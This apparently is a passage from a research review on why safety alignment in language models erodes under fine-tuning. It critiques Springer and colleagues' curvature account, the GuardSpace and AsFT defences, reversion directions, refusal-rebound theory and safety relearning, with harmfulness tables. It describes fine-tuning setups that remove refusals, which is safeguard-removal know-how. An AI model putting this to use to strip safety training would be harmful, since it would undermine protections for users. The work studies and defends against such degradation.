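Springer and colleagues tested parts of this account on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first estimated F for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers in the BeaverTails dataset, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the first condition requires. But a matrix estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so F would have looked low-rank whatever the answers were about. The steep decline among those 100 eigenvalues is more informative, but it doesn't show that safety is unusual without a comparison with ordinary answers.

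They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
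| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Earlier researchers had selected the 100 Alpaca examples because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries or mathematics, practically the same as before, so Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful isn't quite true. Their theory allows for harmless runs, since one of its three conditions may fail, but these runs are hard to reconcile with their description of the damage as unavoidable.

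To connect the damage with geometry, they calculated an overlap score for each weight matrix:

overlap = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

Here ΔW is the change in the matrix during fine-tuning, written as one long vector and compressed in the same way as the gradients. Apart from the factor of ½, this is the formula for the safety cost. Training all the weights gave similar scores for the financial, medical and openly harmful datasets, and much lower scores for the ordinary datasets. The selected Alpaca examples were an exception, because they scored low but made the model much more harmful. Mathematics also fits the pattern poorly in Qwen, where it counts as an ordinary dataset but left the model almost as harmful as the medical advice did.

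With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness, which matters because LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make a Fisher matrix calculated before training less reliable. They also suggest that LoRA may strengthen the curvature effect, which the score doesn't capture.

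Even where the score works, it doesn't show that curvature caused the damage. It uses the completed weight change, so it would be equally high if the gradient had pointed into the sensitive directions from the first step. The formula also doesn't correct for the size of the update. Doubling ΔW quadruples the overlap, so a dataset can score higher just by moving the weights further. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess a dataset's risk in advance, but computing it requires a training run.

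They did not measure the t⁴ exponent. Their table gives harmfulness only at the end of training, and they considered the curvature term to require too much computation. To test the exponent directly, researchers could save the model at many points early in training and plot the fall in the log-probability of refusals against time on log-log axes. A slope near 4 would support their account, while a slope near 2 would suggest that training moved the weights in safety-relevant directions from the start.

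### Defences that restrict later training

Springer and colleagues argue that defences which steer training away from sensitive directions give only temporary protection. They cite GuardSpace (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) as an example, but didn't test it or any similar defence.

GuardSpace restricts which inputs a weight update can respond to. Zhang et al. run several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model, record the inputs X to each layer, and find the directions that those inputs don't use. They combine these directions into a projection matrix P. During fine-tuning, the layer's output for an input x is

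W′x + BAPx

where W′ is frozen and the small matrices B and A are trainable, as in LoRA. For the recorded harmful inputs, PX is zero, so training can't change the layer's output however much B and A change. If the first layer's output stays the same, the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on through the network.

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and every harmful prompt gives a vector of the form (x₁, x₂, 0). The update is then allowed to respond only to the third input. Training can change the layer's output for a mathematics problem that gives (1, 1, 2), but not for a harmful prompt that gives (2, 1, 0). A new kind of harmful prompt that gives (2, 1, 0.5) is only partly protected, because training may change the response to its third component. In real models the protection is probably approximate even for the recorded prompts, since several hundred prompts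 together are likely to have at least a small component in every direction.

The second part of the method splits each weight matrix into components and ranks them by how much they matter for harmful prompts. B and A start from the 128 least important components, and W′ holds the rest.

The published improvement over AsFT, the best earlier defence, comes from training data in which 10 per cent of the examples were harmful. Zhang et al. also varied this share, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples that were otherwise school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of answers to new malicious prompts that a classifier judged unsafe:

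| Harmful share of training data | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 40.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 56.0 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 20.8 | 2.4 |

The original model scored 2.4 per cent, so GuardSpace preserved nearly all of its safety under every condition. But with purely harmless data, LoRA alone raised the score only to 8.8 per cent, and AsFT did slightly better than GuardSpace. GuardSpace's impressive results are therefore for training on harmful examples, whereas Springer and colleagues' theory is mainly about harmless ones.

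Across three models, GuardSpace reduced unsafe answers to an average of 3.2 per cent, compared with 8.8 for AsFT and 45.3 for LoRA. Its average mathematics accuracy was the same as AsFT's. On Gemma-2-9B, however, accuracy fell from 77.2 per cent before training to 70.2 with GuardSpace and 74.2 with AsFT.

Zhang et al. also tested the two parts of GuardSpace separately. With the projection alone, 5.2 per cent of answers were unsafe. With the frozen safety components alone, 52 per cent were unsafe, hardly better than the 56 per cent for ordinary LoRA. The second result resembles Wei and colleagues' freezing result, but it comes from a weaker test, because ordinary LoRA also freezes every original weight and adds an update that can cancel whatever the frozen weights do. GuardSpace starts B and A from unimportant components, but training can still move them elsewhere.

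The projection works without protecting any particular weights. BAP can change every entry of a matrix, as long as the changes don't affect harmful prompts. GuardSpace is therefore poor evidence that safety is stored in a few weights. It fits better with Jain and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless inputs differ in ways that a weight update can exploit. This difference between inputs may also explain why GuardSpace works even though Ponkshe and colleagues couldn't filter harmful changes out of an update. They filtered output directions after training, while GuardSpace restricts input directions throughout training.

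With 120 harmful prompts, 24.8 per cent of the trained model's answers were unsafe. With more than about 220, the figure stayed between 4 and 6 per cent. A few hundred examples therefore seem to cover most of the input directions involved in refusing the test prompts, although prompts in another language or an unusual format might involve others.

### Whether GuardSpace refutes the theory

GuardSpace is consistent with Springer and colleagues' equations, which describe unrestricted training over a short initial period. In those equations, the weights follow a curved path because training can move them in any direction that reduces the loss. The changes GuardSpace permits, however large, don't affect the model's responses to the recorded harmful prompts. Curvature therefore can't change those responses, though it can still change responses to harmful prompts that the projection doesn't cover.

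The results do count against the broader claim that such defences fail because they are fixed at the start. Zhang et al. calculated P once and never updated it. On HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful instructions, the attack success rate stayed close to its minimum through eight passes over the training data, well beyond the first few steps, when the theory predicts the damage should begin. Without the projection, it rose above 20 per cent after six or seven passes.

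Springer and colleagues could reply that 1,000 examples are few. Much longer training might still break the protection, though the theory gives no estimate of when. The experiments also used low-rank updates, the setting where their overlap score failed. It would be fairer to test GuardSpace by running it for longer on harmless data alone and measuring the Fisher matrix and the refusals along the way.

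AsFT, a method developed by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, raises a different problem for the idea of a small safety region. They define the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's. They found that changes along this direction largely preserve safety, while perpendicular changes quickly damage it, and they describe the aligned model as sitting in a "narrow safety basin". During training, AsFT penalises movement perpendicular to the alignment direction.

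AsFT preserves safety by mostly confining training to the alignment direction, whereas the simplest view of localisation suggests leaving that direction alone and training everywhere else. Its success suggests that safety can depend on many directions that alignment training hardly used, which fits better with safety being distributed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Springer and colleagues' calculation for random updates, because a large enough change in any direction will damage a model. The two accounts differ over how large the change must be, so a useful comparison would apply random perturbations of the same length as real fine-tuning updates.

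### A direction that leads back towards earlier behaviour

Training on harmless data might also damage safety by moving a model back towards its state before alignment. In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) suggest that the long early stages of training establish a model's dominant behaviour, that alignment moves the model only a short distance from it, and that later training tends to pull the model back.

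A reversion direction, defined from the model's training history, points from the aligned model towards its earlier state. It is a direction in the space of activations, not weights. During fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between this direction and the change in the model's activations was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Squaring these figures gives the share of the change's squared length that lies along the reversion direction, which rose from about 18 to 42 per cent.

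In all 24 comparisons, the similarity exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions in the same space. But this is a weak test, because a model's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which may make even two unrelated changes more similar than two random vectors.

Blocking movement along the reversion direction during training provides better evidence. After 100 steps, harmfulness was 8.5 per cent with the block and 19 per cent without it, and performance on the new task was barely affected. Movement along this direction therefore seems to cause much of the damage, at least early in training. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that it is the only safety direction, and some of the remaining harmfulness may come from changes elsewhere.

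Springer and colleagues expect harmless training to change the weights at first in directions that don't affect safety, and to curve towards directions that do only later. This is difficult to reconcile with the timing here, since activations had already moved substantially back along the reversion direction after one update. The two studies don't resolve the tension, because a weight change that looks unrelated to safety might still produce a large change in activations along that direction. If the early movement does directly weaken refusals, the damage should grow more like t² than t⁴.

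A single direction in the activations also does not mean that safety is in a small set of weights. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so weight changes spread across the whole network could all push the activations the same way. The result does suggest that the damage is more orderly than the freezing experiment implies. Many different weight changes may lead to one common change in how the model represents requests, and blocking that change could be easier than freezing every weight that contributes to it.

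### Why repetitive refusals may be easier to lose

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also describe a pull back towards earlier behaviour, but they explain it through the model's output probabilities. (They are not the group that measured the safety tax.) They define alignment as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and split the effect of each training step into a "driving force", which depends on whether the new training data resemble acceptable or unacceptable answers, and a "rebound force", which depends on the model's current behaviour.

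The rebound arises because supervised training raises the probability of the tokens in the training data and lowers that of the tokens the model would otherwise have favoured. Let p be the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. In the simplest version of the theory, the rebound force is

−p × R + (1 − p) × N

where R is the sum of the squared probabilities of the first tokens that a refusal might have, and N is the same sum for harmful answers. A negative result means that training pushes the model away from refusing.

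Suppose p is 0.9 and harmful answers begin with ten equally likely tokens, so N is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If every refusal begins with the same token, R is 1 and the force is −0.89. If refusals have four equally likely openings, R is 0.25 and the force is only about −0.22. Ordinary training data have little to do with either kind of answer, so the driving force is weak and the rebound dominates. In a real model, the strength of both forces also depends on how similarly the model processes the training examples and the harmful requests.

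The researchers tested this with base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which they first trained to follow instructions. They then gave each model safety training on one of four datasets, ranging from refusals with a fixed template to refusals in many styles. When they trained the models further on either harmful answers or the Alpaca dataset, those trained on more repetitive refusals became unsafe faster, even when compared at the same level of safety.

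This could explain why safety is fragile without assuming that it depends on a small region of weights. A model could lose its refusals quickly because they all begin in the same way. The explanation also fits Labunets' finding that varied openings make refusals harder to suppress with a single direction. However, Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces in models of this size, and they say only that their results are consistent with the theory. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, not DPO or other preference training.

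### Relearning lost safety

If later training erased safety from the weights, a model that had lost its refusals should relearn them no faster than a model that never had them would learn them. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples, but they didn't compare this with a model that had never learned to refuse.

Huang and colleagues gave copies of a model different amounts of safety training, then trained each copy on unsafe answers until its safety score was about the same as before any safety training. By that measure, the copies now behaved similarly, but when the researchers repeated the original safety training, the copies that had received more of it the first time improved faster.

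The earlier training evidently left an effect that the safety score didn't show. Part of this effect may have been familiarity with the wording of the training data rather than a lasting ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Using a new set of differently worded refusals in the final stage would help to distinguish between the two.

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang et al., 2026), a study separate from the GuardSpace work, reports an even faster recovery. A single safety example fully restored safety in five aligned models, regardless of how many harmful examples had damaged it, and the models remained as useful as before. Zhang et al. attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient, meaning that the correction needs only a few directions in each weight matrix. The low rank is partly unavoidable with one example, because each token adds a rank-one term to a matrix's gradient.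 An example with 50 tokens therefore can't give a rank above 50, even in a matrix with thousands of dimensions. But the success of such a limited correction still shows that restoring refusals doesn't require rebuilding a mechanism spread across thousands of directions.

We would expect fast relearning if harmful training had bypassed the original safety mechanism and left much of it in place. But fast relearning doesn't show which weights hold what remains of the mechanism, or whether they are the weights Wei and colleagues identified. Researchers could test this by resetting different groups of weights to their values from before safety training and seeing which resets make relearning slow again.

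What remains may also not be specific to safety. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews. They found it again when they trained models to behave badly, corrected them, and then repeated the bad training, which brought the bad behaviour back within a few steps.
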